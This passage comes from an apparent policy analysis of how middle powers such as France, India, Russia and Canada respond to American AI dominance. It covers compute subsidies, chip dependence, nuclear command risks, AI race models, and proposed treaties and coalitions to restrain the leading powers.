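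By February 2026 India's scheme offered about 38,000 processors, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, promised 20,000 more. If all 38,000 were as powerful as an H100, they would make up 0.2% of the world's AI compute. Subsidising the rental of chips gets many small users started quickly, but it spreads the chips among them.

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, got the largest early allocation. In April 2025 the government chose it to build a national language model and gave it 4,096 H100s for six months. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice, so the most Sarvam could have used is

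$$4{,}096 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 1.6 \times 10^{7} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

That is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Sarvam also needed time for experiments and failed runs, so its finished models probably took much less.

In May 2025 the Indian company Sarvam released its first attempt, Sarvam-M, which it had made by training Mistral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral, further on Indian languages. The investor Deedy Das called it embarrassing that only 23 people had downloaded it in two days. Downloads are a poor measure of demand because most users would reach such a model through an app, but the episode raised the question of whether people wanted it. It also showed how a country that is behind in AI can save money by building on the work of another that is behind. In February 2026 Sarvam presented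 two models that it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

Language gives India a reason to build its own models apart from the risk of being cut off from foreign ones. A model built mainly for English breaks Hindi or Tamil words into many small tokens, so each sentence costs more and takes longer to process. Sarvam said in 2024 that its model needed 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in Indian languages, compared with four to eight for other multilingual models. This advantage may not last. OpenAI had already cut the number of tokens for a sample of Hindi text by about two-thirds with GPT-4o that year, and India's many potential users give it good reason to continue.

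### Cheap AI for a billion people

India's main aim is to get AI to many people cheaply, as it has already done with other digital services. Aadhaar gives almost every resident a digital identity, and UPI, a public payment system that any bank or app can use, made phone payments free and widespread within a few years. The government hopes to spread AI the same way, through shared data, subsidised computing, and a public translation service called Bhashini. A service that answers farmers' spoken questions about crop disease in Marathi, for example, can be useful without the most advanced model.

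So far, American companies are doing much of the distribution of AI in India. From November 2025, OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of its cheaper paid plan, and Google gave customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network, 18 free months of its premium plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India.

These offers help adoption but hurt domestic models. Sarvam can't easily charge for something a richer competitor gives away, and when the free period ends, Indians will be used to the American products and American companies will hold their data. A UPI for AI would need common rules that let users switch models without losing much, and India could write those rules even if every model were foreign.

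Slow adoption would be dangerous for India too. Its IT outsourcing industry employs over five million people, many of whom do the kind of programming and customer support that AI now does well. An Indian-owned model wouldn't save those jobs if foreign clients stopped sending the work.

### Suppliers in every camp

India spreads its dependence across countries more deliberately than France does. In the supercomputer deal that Joshi describes, G42, a state-owned Emirati group, agreed in February 2026 to install an 8-exaflop machine in India with Cerebras, an American chip company. The Indian and Emirati governments formalised the deal during Narendra Modi's visit to Abu Dhabi in May. The Emirates pay for the machine, which uses American chips and is subject to Indian rules, including a requirement to keep the data in the country. It is about as powerful as 8,000 H100s at low precision, or roughly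 a fifth of the IndiaAI pool.

The deal with Abu Dhabi gives India a large computer without requiring it to pay for the machine or hand over its data. India still needs good relations with both Abu Dhabi and Washington, so the deal adds a supplier without replacing the American one. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have each promised to spend well over $10 billion in India, which lets New Delhi make them compete on price, but an American export order would bind all three.

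Russia is important to India for weapons and oil but hardly matters for its AI. According to SIPRI, Russia supplied 36% of India's arms imports in 2020–24, down from 72% in 2010–14, while France supplied 33%. Russian AI has little to offer a country that can buy American chips. China can help only indirectly. India distrusts Chinese companies and has banned many of their apps, but in January 2025 Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers, where the data would stay out of China's reach.

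The Indian company Nayara lost Microsoft software because of a Russian shareholder, which shows that hedges can interfere with each other.

India's military AI is small and partly imported. In 2019 the defence ministry set up a council and a project agency for it and earmarked about $12 million a year, less than a twentieth of AMIAD's budget. The services also pay for AI out of other funds. In 2022 the ministry presented 75 AI products, including surveillance tools and translation software. During the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India used Israeli-designed attack drones and Akashteer, a domestic network that automates air defence by combining radar data. None of these needed a frontier model, and depending on one would give the Indian army a vulnerability it doesn't have now.

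### New Delhi and Pax Silica

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration gained the support of 88 countries and international organisations, including both the United States and China, which had not both supported the Paris declaration. Agreement required making everything in it voluntary. Most of it concerns spreading AI's benefits, with shared collections of tools and examples that poorer countries can use.

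Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Sarvam, also voluntarily committed to publishing anonymised data on how people use AI and to testing their models in more languages. These commitments suit India, since poor performance in Indian languages is one of its main complaints about foreign models. Vaishnaw counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, much of it from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani. Like the French pledges, these run over many years and are unenforceable.

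India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, at the summit, after missing its launch two months earlier. Members sign a political declaration that isn't legally binding. Membership gave India a place in discussions about chips and minerals, but no reserved quantity of processors or guaranteed access to models. The June order covered Indians along with everyone else.

In August 2025 Donald Trump added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. He removed it in early February 2026, stating in his order that India had committed to stop. In a trade framework from the same week, the two countries promised to increase trade in graphics processors. The chips were therefore part of a deal in which the United States used access to its market to restrict India's dealings with Russia. If American AI becomes more valuable, the United States will also be able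 to threaten to cut off India's access to it.

### Independence that stops at the chip

| Layer | France | India | Could Washington interrupt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Nvidia | Nvidia, Cerebras and other American designs | yes, by refusing export licences |
| Chips already installed | keep working | keep working | not directly, but spare parts and updates could stop |
| Buildings | mostly foreign money | Indian conglomerates and American companies | only where the owner is American |
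| Cloud services | largely American, with French alternatives | largely American, with Indian alternatives | yes, for American providers |
| Models | Mistral | Sarvam and others | not once the weights are on local machines |
| Electricity | nuclear surplus | mostly coal, with fast-growing solar | no |

Neither country can make advanced AI chips or will be able to soon. Joshi cites a finding that Nvidia alone supplied the processors for 52% of the sovereign AI infrastructure projects that one American think tank tracked. Cerebras and AMD, which they could buy from instead, are also American companies.

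A chip embargo would work slowly. French and Indian data centres would keep running, but because the world's stock of compute keeps growing, a country that received no new chips would have only about 9% of its former share of that stock after two years. National models can therefore sustain a country through a dispute lasting some months, but they are poor protection against a lasting break with the United States unless Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough to replace American ones.

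Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects more broadly that private companies now hold much of the power that middle powers hope to win. Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP. Comparing market value with annual output exaggerates the point, and the June order showed that a government can still tell its companies what to do. But the US government gave that order, and the only comparable companies that France and India could command are Mistral and Sarvam.

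### Adopting AI or owning it

Leicht and Ball think most of this effort is misdirected. In their paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, they warn middle powers against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives" while other countries put frontier AI to work. They want governments to focus instead on tasks such as securing access to imported models by contract, preparing public offices to use them, and designing taxes that still raise money when income shifts from wages to foreign owners of AI.

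The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge objects to the idea of an AI race. It argues that the leading companies may be in a nearly zero-sum fight for customers, but countries aren't, and that a government that thinks they are will see its interest in AI as choosing a side.

What France and India have gained so far supports the view that using AI benefits them more than building it. India has 100 million weekly users of a leading chatbot built elsewhere, while 23 people downloaded the Indian model Sarvam-M. France's €2.4 billion strategy would probably have done more for French growth if the money had gone into getting small companies and hospitals to use AI, although this cannot be tested.

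People who expect the frontier premium to be large reply that if the best models can do research and design weapons that the others can't, a country that reorganises itself around imported AI gives its supplier a much stronger threat. In the insurance formula, successful adoption raises $V$, so a government that follows Leicht and Ball's advice needs more protection.

Leicht seems to accept this, since he told Reed that allied democracies should build frontier models together. His two positions are consistent if each country handles its own adoption and a large group of countries shares ownership.

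*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, also regards guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It considers both a European frontier project and secure access to foreign models, but concentrates on access because a successful project would cost so much. A contract with an American company offers little protection against an American government order, so the guarantee has to rest on something Europe could withhold in return.

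The formula gives a rough idea of when the joint project would pay. Suppose that cut-offs have a 20% chance each year and last two years, and that a real frontier model would preserve 60 percentage points more of the value than the best fallback. At $125 billion a year, the project is worth buying if

$$0.2 \times V \times 2 \times 0.6 > 125, \quad \text{so} \quad V > \$520 \text{ billion a year.}$$

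That is about 1.5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia. Frontier AI could plausibly add that much within a few years, but this threshold applies only if the project is certain to succeed. If it had a one-in-four chance of reaching the frontier, $V$ would have to be over $2 trillion, or about 6% of their GDP. With a 5% chance of a six-month cut-off, as in the earlier table, no believable value of $V$ would justify the project.

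Disagreements about sovereign AI are often about how much extra it costs and how reliable the United States is. A government that is unsure about both can start with the cheap measures: enough chips at home to run essential services, copies of the best open models, and software that lets a ministry switch models in a day. France and India have each done some of this, but neither could yet move its hospitals, banks and offices off American services overnight.

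## Do these responses make catastrophe more likely?

Some of these responses could hurt people who have no part in the race, though a French model that keeps hospitals running during a cut-off harms nobody abroad. *Against racing to AGI* calls a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. It argues that AI creates several such risks, and that the arguments for them rest on different assumptions, so doubting one risk gives little reason to doubt the rest.

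A follower's choices could contribute to a nuclear war started by mistake or in haste, a war started on purpose, the loss of control of an AI system, or the spread of dangerous abilities to more people. The evidence is strongest for nuclear mistakes, because near misses have already happened.

### Nuclear war by mistake

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would be much larger. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust.

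A state that fears for its nuclear weapons has more reason to act on such an alarm. Let $p$ be the chance that the alarm is real, $\ell$ what the state loses by waiting if it is, and $m$ the cost of launching by mistake. Launching at once looks better when

$$p\,\ell > (1-p)\,m, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{m}{m+\ell}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 100. If most of the weapons would survive an attack, $\ell$ might be 10, and a leader should launch only if at least 91% sure of an attack. If none would survive, $\ell$ might be 100, and the threshold falls to 50%. Leaders wouldn't calculate this in a crisis, but the example shows why vulnerable weapons are dangerous to everyone. The threshold falls even if the state only believes its weapons are vulnerable, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make governments quick to launch.

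SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) accepts that AI can improve the warning systems themselves, but warns that it also speeds up decisions and adds new weaknesses. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI-nuclear nexus* lists some of these weaknesses: developers have little data on nuclear crises to train a system on, an enemy could tamper with that data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and officers under pressure may trust an output because it looks objective.

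A system could also do harm while working as its designers intended. Zatsepina distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from a malfunction, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side misjudges how the other will see a deliberate act. Russian doctrine favours acting early to restrain an opponent, so an American system built on American ideas of deterrence might mistake a Russian warning for preparations to attack. Zatsepina concludes that AI is more likely to destabilise deterrence than to stabilise it, but the argument is conceptual and Zatsepina makes no claim about what Russia has installed.

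Drones and precision missiles add another danger because they can hit nuclear forces during a conventional war. Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI-targeted weapons might do this and provoke nuclear retaliation. Kimball also says that India launched such an attack on Pakistan in 2025, but doesn't name the target. Pakistan didn't respond with nuclear weapons, and neither did Russia when Ukraine destroyed some of its bombers that year. This is reassuring, but two cases are a small sample.

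### Perimeter

The Soviet Union made waiting less risky. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) explains that since the early 1970s Soviet forces had mainly planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, which required reserve command posts and several ways of sending orders. When the warning system detected an attack, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" that enabled the later steps.

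The Soviet Perimeter system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, went on duty in 1985. By the usual account, it worked only after someone switched it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership was lost, the crew of a deep bunker could launch command rockets that would transmit the launch order to the surviving missiles as they flew across the country.

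Perimeter can make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who doubts an alarm can switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation will still follow if the alarm is real and the leader dies. Perimeter therefore lowers $\ell$ in the formula. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, defended it on these grounds. But switching it on also creates a new way for things to go wrong, and the crew in the bunker are the last people who could notice.

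In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* used procurement records to describe a huge building programme at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals that houses part of the Perimeter system. Podvig accepts that Russia has upgraded the site but objects to "reactivated", because Russia never switched Perimeter off. He sees no sign that the principles behind it have changed, and considers it normal for any nuclear force to have a command system that can survive an attack.

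The motive is less certain. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, a Russian government newspaper, quotes two Western experts on the investigation. Jeffrey Lewis thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities, and Tom Røseth points to the bunker-busting bombs the United States used in Iran. AI may be one of the capabilities that worry Moscow, but that is an inference.

The most alarming claim is that Russia's modernised Perimeter system can retaliate without a final human decision, once somebody has activated it in the relevant mode. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, attributes this to one of the system's developers. If this is true, Russia has removed the most important safeguard. The claim deserves some caution because it is one person's account of a secret system, reported by an exiled opponent of the Kremlin.

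Even then, Perimeter wouldn't need AI in the modern sense. A machine can check for explosions and a dead radio link with fixed rules, whereas the systems that worry RSIS learn from data. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to put AI tools into nuclear command, but public details about Russia are scarce. Russia's clearest step towards automation is probably Poseidon, the uncrewed nuclear torpedo, which would presumably have to navigate itself for much of the journey.

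Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A government that expects AI to help an enemy find its missiles and kill its leaders will want retaliation to depend on fewer people. But it could get much of the same assurance from more bunkers, more radio links or a submarine at sea, without automating the decision to launch. There is no public evidence that France, India or Israel has tried to automate a launch.

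### Promises of human control

Russia, France and India have all promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements.

| State | Latest public commitment |
|---|---|
| Russia | in its 2026 report under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, human judgment plays a decisive role, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
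| France | human control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, promised in 2022 with Britain and the United States and recalled in 2026 |
| India | nuclear decisions will stay under human control, according to its foreign secretary in February 2026 |
| Israel | none listed |

The United States, China, Britain and Pakistan have made similar statements. But the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are holding no active talks on how to put the principle into practice. People usually distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, from one "on the loop", who can only step in to stop it. Without agreed definitions, Russia could truthfully call a president's choice to switch on Perimeter the decisive human decision, even if a machine did everything afterwards.

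Russia has also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2025 on AI in nuclear command, Russia objected that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. France, Britain and the United States complained that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems, according to RSIS. India abstained. The promises are still useful because a government that broke one would have to explain itself, but outsiders can't check whether governments are keeping them.

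### Deliberate war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then racing for it invites attack. Rivals might hold back because they don't understand what is at stake, can't see the project, or still hope to win. A second-tier power lacks the last reason. Katzke and Futerman name Russia and China as states that might risk an attack with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited.

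The paper adopts the assumptions behind this argument in order to criticise them. A preventive attack also looks unwise for Russia, so the evidence for this danger is weaker than the evidence for nuclear accidents.

### Race models and loss of control

The usual worry about competition is that developers will neglect safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

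Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. When $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To win, the runner-up has to choose a safety level at least $\Delta$ below the leader's, which would be worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. If it lets the leader win, it expects $s(1-e)$. It gives up when the second amount is at least as large, so the safest level the leader can afford is

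$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. With $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.8 it is 20%. If the lead is 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.5, it is 60%.

More teams usually make disaster more likely, because the top two tend to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and $e$ is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. But when teams know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team.

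This result assumes that extra teams are as likely to be capable as the existing ones, so it does not show that every French or Indian attempt to catch up adds to the danger. If the United States has a capability of 1, China 0.8 and Russia 0.05, the chance of disaster in the model is 80% with or without Russia, because only the gap between the top two, $\Delta$, matters. A second-tier power would add to the danger by helping the runner-up narrow that gap, for example if the Netherlands sold China its best chipmaking machines.

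Other models also suggest that states far behind matter less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard cuts corners if it is highly hostile and fairly close to the leader in capability, while one that is less capable or less hostile holds back unless it catches up. France is too far behind the United States and not hostile enough to meet these conditions, and Russia is hostile enough but too far behind. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out unless it has some chance of becoming the favourite. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that it assumes two equal players and leaves out smaller states.

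Luís Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000) gives a reason why a laggard might take bigger gambles. In its model, two rivals with fixed budgets choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same line, they succeed or fail together, so the gap never changes. Suppose the leader takes a line with a 50% chance of success, and the only other line has a 40% chance. A laggard on the other line gains a step when it succeeds and the leader fails, which happens 20% of the time, and loses a step 30% of the time. It falls further behind on average, but it has some chance of catching up, which it wouldn't have if it copied the leader. Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003) gets a similar result for safe and risky technologies.

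Cabral's result depends on the two lines of research being almost equally promising, and he suspects that it changes with more than two players. A leader can copy a single rival's every move, but it can't copy several rivals at once. In these models, "risky" means likely to fail, not likely to hurt others. A French laboratory that bets on an unusual, cheaper way of training models is taking this kind of risk without endangering anyone.

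Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile is both an odd line of research, which richer rivals had abandoned, and a dangerous one. In August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa on the White Sea killed at least five people and released radiation. American officials blamed an attempt to recover a Burevestnik from the seabed. The harm was local, but the accident is better evidence than any model that a state trying to offset a rival's lead will accept dangers that the rival avoids.

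A follower might also spoil a leader's attempt to be careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation called Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses out of fear of disaster and the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, races on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms, with the leader pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. France and Russia couldn't overtake a paused leader for years, so China, or America if China led, would decide how long a pause could last.

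Second-tier powers could also lose control of their own AI. They would probably encounter any dangerous behaviour after the leaders had, which should help unless they were using stolen or borrowed models that their engineers didn't understand. This is conjecture, as is most of the argument that second-tier powers make loss of control more likely.

### Dangerous tools in more hands

Dangerous tools have spread from a leading power to its rivals before. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The following month, a worm called WannaCry used one of them to hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Russia used the same tool in its NotPetya attack that June.

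Stolen model weights could spread the same way, and nobody could recall them. Some analysts fear that AI will help people make new biological weapons, which would be far worse than a computer worm, but no such attack has happened.

Specialist countries spread tools by selling them. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to governments around the world, with export licences from Israel's defence ministry. Pegasus can take over a phone without its owner touching anything, and some governments used it against journalists and opposition politicians. This abuse was serious but not catastrophic, though it suggests that a country whose niche is cyber or autonomous weapons will find it hard to keep its best products from dangerous customers.

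### How followers can lower the risk

WannaCry also shows that people outside the leading states can help contain an attack. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the worm's spread by registering a web address that it checked before attacking. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. If they share warnings and fixes, a flaw that a frontier model finds does less harm.

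Second-tier powers can also test the leaders' models, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Claude Fable 5. A tester with no product to sell has less reason to overlook a problem. But the tester depends on the developer for access, and finding a flaw doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

Followers may reduce the risk most by making victory less valuable. Roussel and colleagues find that as the winner's advantage shrinks, a mutual pause becomes stable even when countries fear disaster less. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack shrink that advantage, and cheap open-weight models shrink the economic part of it. Lower enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so a leader that shares its gains could make its rivals less desperate.

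A follower can even agree not to pursue a risky technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a deal, which neither side needs a court to enforce. Russia seems a poor candidate while it is under an embargo, but India might accept.

Several responses reduce one danger but increase another. A larger nuclear force discourages conquest but gives a frightened government more weapons to launch by mistake. Publishing AI models weakens a monopoly but helps criminals. In the table, "events" means that something similar has happened on a smaller scale, "models" means that the entry follows from a formal or worked example, and "conjecture" means that it rests on plausible reasoning alone.

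| Response | Nuclear war by mistake or haste | Deliberate war | Loss of control of AI | Wider access to dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up | little effect (conjecture) | little effect (conjecture) | raises it only near the frontier (models) | raises it if the state publishes a leading model (conjecture) |
| Asymmetric response | raises it if drones hit nuclear forces (events, so far without escalation) | may raise it by making attacks cheaper (conjecture) | little effect (conjecture) | raises it through drones and malware (events) |
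| Nuclear compensation | raises it (events) | lowers the risk of conquest (events) | lowers it if winning is worth less (models) | little effect (conjecture) |
| Spoiling | raises it if sabotage reaches command networks (conjecture) | raises it (models) | could go either way (conjecture) | raises it if the state publishes stolen code (events) |
| Niche specialisation | little effect (conjecture) | little effect (conjecture) | raises it if sales help the runner-up catch up (models) | raises it where the niche is hacking tools (events) |
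| Hedging | little effect (conjecture) | lowers it by leaving a fallback (models) | little effect (conjecture) | may raise it by supporting open-weight models (conjecture) |
| Siding with a leader | little effect (conjecture) | could go either way (conjecture) | lowers it if the front-runner's lead grows, raises it if the runner-up gains (models) | lowers it if the leader shares defences (conjecture) |
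| Coordinating | lowers it if promises of human control become checkable (conjecture) | may lower it (conjecture) | lowers it if states share the work of testing models (conjecture) | lowers it through joint cyber defence (events) |

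## Can second-tier powers slow or bind the leaders?

Second-tier powers can make the race a little safer by testing models and sharing warnings, but the United States and China still decide how fast it goes. No follower can change that alone, though a group of them might. The three main ideas are to withhold trade until the leaders stop, offer support in return for access and guarantees, or build a shared supply of AI.

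### A treaty without the leaders

The most ambitious idea is a treaty in which middle powers promise to prevent anyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence. They could start without American or Chinese consent.

The treaty would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Early signatories could therefore show that they were willing without making sacrifices, or provoking a leader, while the group was still weak. Once the treaty took effect, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a state continued with dangerous research, members would jointly raise the penalties in agreed steps, from targeted sanctions to a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and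 claim a right of self-defence, which would make sabotage a way of enforcing the treaty.

Supporters hope that the two leaders would eventually prefer joining to racing. Each could greatly harm the other by joining first, and the one left outside would face everyone else alone.

The population threshold is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30% of the world's GDP but have only about 9% of its people. They would need India, which has nearly 18%, or Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. Neither threshold measures what would hurt a leader most. Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, but it has less than 1% of the world's GDP and population, and most governments don't recognise it as a state that could sign a treaty.

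To check compliance, the treaty would rely on separate verification rules, such as those drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Its 2025 draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Inspectors could count chips inside member states, but elsewhere members would have to use satellites, customs records and spies, which could easily miss a better algorithm.

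Such a limit would also restrict the second-tier powers' own projects. The chips that India lent to Sarvam could have performed up to 26 times as many operations as the draft treaty allows in one training run. By restricting AI services from non-members, the treaty's members would also impose something like the June cut-off on themselves, with no end date. This would be a large sacrifice for India, where 100 million people use ChatGPT every week.

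If a leader refused to stop, members could only keep raising the penalties. Supporters accept that even complete isolation might fail once a leader believed superintelligence was close, because the leader would accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. They therefore want governments to act early, but governments are least likely to believe in the danger then.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the idea some support. It restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. The US Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it took effect, after the American chemical industry had warned of lost exports. But the United States had helped to write the treaty and was already destroying its chemical weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state supported it or has joined since. Trade penalties may be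 enough to move a leader that is already half willing, but there is much less reason to think they would stop an unwilling one.

### Support in return for access

Forethought's plan would require less of the leaders than the treaty would. Forethought assumes that the United States needs allied chips, diplomacy and military help to beat China, and argues that allies should ask for something in return. The plan needs only liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU's members, which is a much smaller group than the treaty needs.

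Second-tier powers would first demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. This might be enough to keep them prosperous, since AI produces value only in combination with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.

The allies would then use their remaining leverage to demand an AI that refuses to help the United States or China crush other states. If a leader seemed headed for total dominance, Forethought proposes that the allies also ask for a pause, though it thinks Washington might refuse.

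Access is fairly easy to check, because a customer notices when a model stops responding. It is harder to know whether the customer is getting the best model, because a developer could keep its strongest system for its own researchers without breaking a promise of equal commercial terms.

A promise about how superintelligence will behave is far harder to check, because inspecting the training run wouldn't show whether somebody could later override the model. Forethought compares the problem to working out "who would win this civil war". It suggests pressing for smaller commitments in the meantime, such as publishing the rules for how powerful AI in the US government behaves and requiring military AI to obey international law.

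If Washington refused, the allies would offer their chips, equipment and diplomatic support to Beijing. American officials have not taken such threats seriously, as the dispute over ASML's machines showed. Carrying out the threat could also make the race more dangerous by helping China close the gap. Forethought itself lists fiercer competition and a higher risk of war among the drawbacks of strengthening middle powers.

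### Pooling models and computers

Allies could also pool their money, chips and researchers to build models together. Having another supplier would let them put pressure on a leader without having to punish it. The group would have to include states with plenty of money and electricity, and preferably the makers of scarce chip components.

Partners could check one another's contributions with ordinary audits. But each would want a copy of the finished model in its own territory, because the host country could otherwise cut off its partners, as Washington did in June. A leader that disliked the project could refuse to license the chips.

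Pooling also wouldn't slow the race directly. It would add another developer and, at best, make winning less profitable for the leaders. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* suggests a more modest British and Canadian partnership to put AI to use, which allies in Europe and Asia could join later to share the cost. That would be cheaper and probably more useful to its members, but it would give them even less influence over what the leaders build.

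### Why members would defect

Any coalition that wants to pressure a leader has a free-rider problem. Suppose five suppliers threaten to withhold their goods unless a leader accepts limits on its most dangerous research. If the leader accepts, everybody is safer, so all five gain 10, including any that didn't take part. Each participant adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success and loses 2 in sales. The leader offers any supplier that drops out private access to its best models, worth 3.

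If $k$ of the others take part, a supplier can expect

$$\text{staying} = 10 \times 0.15(k+1) - 2, \qquad \text{leaving} = 10 \times 0.15k + 3.$$

| Others taking part | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 3 |

Each power gets 3.5 more by leaving the coalition than by staying, whatever the others do. So all five leave and get 3 each, although they would each have got 5.5 if all had stayed. They may not even keep the 3, because a leader has little reason to continue providing private access once there is no coalition to break.

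Members could punish deserters. Making desertion unattractive takes a total penalty of 3.5, which is about 0.9 each if four members remain but falls entirely on one member if only one remains. This is a good reason for the treaty's trade penalties, and for not starting until the group is large.

A coalition is more stable when every member is indispensable. Suppose the leader has a 75% chance of giving in if all five suppliers hold out, and no chance if any of them leaves. A supplier then gets 5.5 by staying and 3 by leaving, so it stays as long as it trusts the others to stay. But the leader can now break the coalition by buying off just one supplier with an offer worth more than 5.5.

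Governments are already tempted to seek separate deals. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends that Britain build enough leverage to secure guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI before the present parliament ends. That is reasonable advice for Britain, but Washington could grant this access through a private deal that did nothing for Canada or Japan.

### Canada's coalition

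Canada has done the most to organise other middle powers. At Davos in January 2026, its prime minister, Mark Carney, called on them to work together against greater powers. In February, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes it as a way for trusted partners to cooperate on advanced technologies.

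Canada's national AI strategy, published in June, describes AI as a game of scale "dominated by hegemons and hyperscalers" and calls on democracies to pool what they have, as quoted in AJC's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). The government had already signed 12 international partnerships, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). CIGI's *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* calls the alliance with Germany the strategy's most promising geopolitical idea, but criticizes the strategy for glossing over how great-power competition could speed up unsafe deployment.

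Some people close to the effort doubt it has any force yet. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa a few days after the June cut-off, where a policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser thought Canada needed a coalition to gain bargaining power. Another participant said that people working on frontier models in California wanted middle powers to step in because they didn't trust their own government. That same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked the G7 for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that America could lead one. Such a coalition might do useful work on safety, but it would do little to restrain the United States.

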